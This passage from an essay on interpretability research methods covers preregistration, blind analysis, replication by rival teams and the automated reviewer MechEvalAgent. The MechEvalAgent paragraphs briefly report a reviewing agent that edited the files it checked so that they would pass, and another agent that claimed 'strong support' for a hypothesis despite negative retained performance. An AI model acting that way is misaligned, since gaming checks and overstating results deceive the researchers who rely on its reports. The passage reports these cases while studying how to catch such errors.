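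Testing a second task would catch that mistake, but it could also count against a correct role. If a model uses the same copying head in two tasks, ablating the head will damage both, even though "copies tokens" describes the head correctly. The result also depends on the search method. When Li and Subramani used a second method, the extra damage for heads and MLP layers rose from 0.7 to 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than the 0.56 between the first method's circuits for different tasks.

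### Predictions fixed in advance

Researchers can calculate a circuit's score in several reasonable ways, and they may end up using the one that suits their hypothesis. *Preregistration* limits this freedom by having them record the hypothesis, test, analysis and threshold for success before they see the results.

Researchers who record their predictions in advance sometimes have to report that they were wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of confidence in language models, began with two hypotheses, and both failed. The first was that, after a user had tried to mislead the model, an internal signal would predict correct answers better than the model's stated confidence. The signal's advantage was too small to meet the threshold. The paper reports both failures and labels almost everything found afterwards as exploratory. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of what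 goes wrong when people merge the weights of several models, 7 of 14 recorded predictions held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) found the reverse of what it set out to support. Without a record, it would have been easy to present each surprise as the original prediction, though three examples don't show how many such failures go unreported elsewhere.

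A threshold fixed in advance is only as good as the test behind it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds for a full explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets match:

| What the explanation had to match | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Error below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Its weights | Error below 0.001 | 0 |
| The effects of patching its components | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
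| The effects of ablating its components | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

The explanation missed the first threshold by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reports the miss without relaxing the rule. It passed the other three tests, but those passes mean very little, as McCann also points out. The thresholds stayed the same, but two changes of method made those three tests impossible to fail. McCann had planned to write a program by hand and compile it with Tracr, but instead built the explanation from the trained model's own weights, so it was bound to match them. McCann had also planned to predict the effects of patching with attribution patching. On three of five trained models, those predictions were negatively correlated with the measured effects, so McCann switched to a method whose predictions must equal the measured effects apart from rounding.

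The same thresholds were more useful when McCann applied the explanation to other transformers trained on the same task. Correlations between predicted and measured effects were only 0.52 to 0.69, and the explanation clearly failed. McCann says these failures led to the paper's main idea, that separately trained models store similar information along rotated directions.

Even a preregistered test that could fail may not distinguish between two rival hypotheses. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model adding two digits works out whether to carry a one before it answers. The researcher predicts in advance that a linear probe on the last token of the question will detect the carry with at least 90% accuracy, and the probe reaches 97%. That result may also fit the rival hypothesis that the model has only copied the two digits to that position and has not added them yet.

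A linear probe gives each piece of information a weight and adds the weights up. If the digits are 7 and 5, the probe can give them weights of 7 and 5, get 12, and report a carry because 12 is more than 9.5, in which case the probe has done the addition itself. The rival hypothesis predicts the same success if the copies of the digits are readable, and Merin found that a probe could read both numbers in bare additions with 96–100% accuracy. If the result had a probability of 0.95 under each hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 1. Preregistration stopped the researcher from lowering the threshold, but it did not make the result any better at distinguishing the two hypotheses.

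Merin also runs the same probe on the digits themselves and counts only the accuracy beyond that baseline. This comparison can't reveal anything about the carry, because a probe can reach 100% accuracy from the digits alone. Merin therefore tests values such as the remainder when the sum is divided by 5, which a linear probe cannot fully recover from two separate digits. Merin also replaces plus with minus, because if a model merely mixes its inputs, a probe should read the sum and the difference about equally well.

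Merin also fixed a range in which the verdict would be "unclear". One experiment on the model Ouro-1.4B replaced the activity that seemed to carry an intermediate value with activity from another problem. This changed the answer in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. Under the rule, a difference of at least 10 percentage points would show that the model used the value, and a difference reliably below 2 points would show that it did not. The result fell between these thresholds, so Merin left the question open.

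### Blind analysis, rival teams and re-running the work

In a *blind analysis*, the people who interpret the data do not know which result would support the hypothesis. Similarly, the readers in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study looked for patterns without knowing which sets of sentences were random. Blinding prevents expectations from influencing how someone reads a result, but it cannot improve a badly chosen experiment, and people may guess what the researchers have hidden. Mueller and colleagues also hide data, keeping a private test set in their benchmark so that nobody can tune a method to it. For the Mary and John task, this set contains new names and objects.

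A second team can make different choices from the start. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which several research groups analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results. Such disagreement shows how much a finding depends on the analyst, but agreement is weaker evidence if the teams share habits. In the dispute over permutation networks, a rival team noticed the cosets that the first had missed, but both overlooked how the neurons work together.

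Re-running the original code catches ordinary errors. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system based on Claude Code that reviews interpretability research by running its code. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold for new data or another model. One agent repeats the experiments without seeing the original report, so this part of the review is partly blind. Another agent then compares the new results with the original ones.

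Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 research outputs, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. Human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. One agent tried to replicate the Mary and John study and wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents may repeat conclusions they remember from published papers. In another case, the code calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples. This was not disclosed, and the human expert did not notice it.

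The full system, which could run the code, agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time. Versions that could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed about 45% of the time on average. The full system usually took under half an hour to review an agent's work and about an hour to review a person's, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours.

The figure of 51 extra failures may somewhat overstate the system's advantage. Bai and colleagues ran the system three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, whereas only one expert, who was also an author of the paper, examined each output. The experts rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they rated only one of the three runs. In early trials, the reviewing agent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that it could pass them. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access.

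MechEvalAgent missed 20 of the failures that people found, some of which required judgement about what a result meant. Even a successful re-run doesn't help to choose between two hypotheses if both predicted the original result.

### How these checks compare with a matrix

A competing-hypotheses matrix and the checks above mostly address different errors.

| Error | Check most likely to catch it | Would a matrix catch it? |
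|---|---|---|
| The method finds the same thing in a network that lacks the mechanism | Null model | Only if "no mechanism" is a column and its probability is realistic |
| The method misses mechanisms that are there | Network with a known answer | No |
| The circuit includes connections that do little | Minimality test | No |
| The circuit changes with the sample or settings | Resampling and varied settings | No |
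| The component serves many tasks, not just the one studied | Testing other tasks | Only if a general role is a column |
| The researcher changes the threshold after seeing the result | Preregistration | No |
| The code does not do what the report says | Re-running the work | No |
| The result is equally likely under two listed roles | A null model built to match the rival, where possible | Yes, if the researcher predicts both correctly |
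| Nobody has thought of the true role | A rival team, sometimes | No |

The matrix is most useful in the second-to-last row of the table. A researcher can pass every other check with an experiment whose result two roles predict equally well, because the usual null models, resampling and re-runs do not require anyone to name the second role. But the results and probabilities in the matrix may be wrong, and several of the other checks can correct them.

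The experiment with "quietly" could show whether head 2.6 in Pythia-160M follows position or nouns. The researcher could first build one network with a head that follows nouns and another with a head that attends to the previous token, then run the new sentences through both. If the measurement did not distinguish the two heads, it would be no use on head 2.6. If it did, the researcher would record what each account predicts, and what range of results would count as unclear, before running the sentences through Pythia. Another person could repeat the analysis without being told which result the researcher expected.
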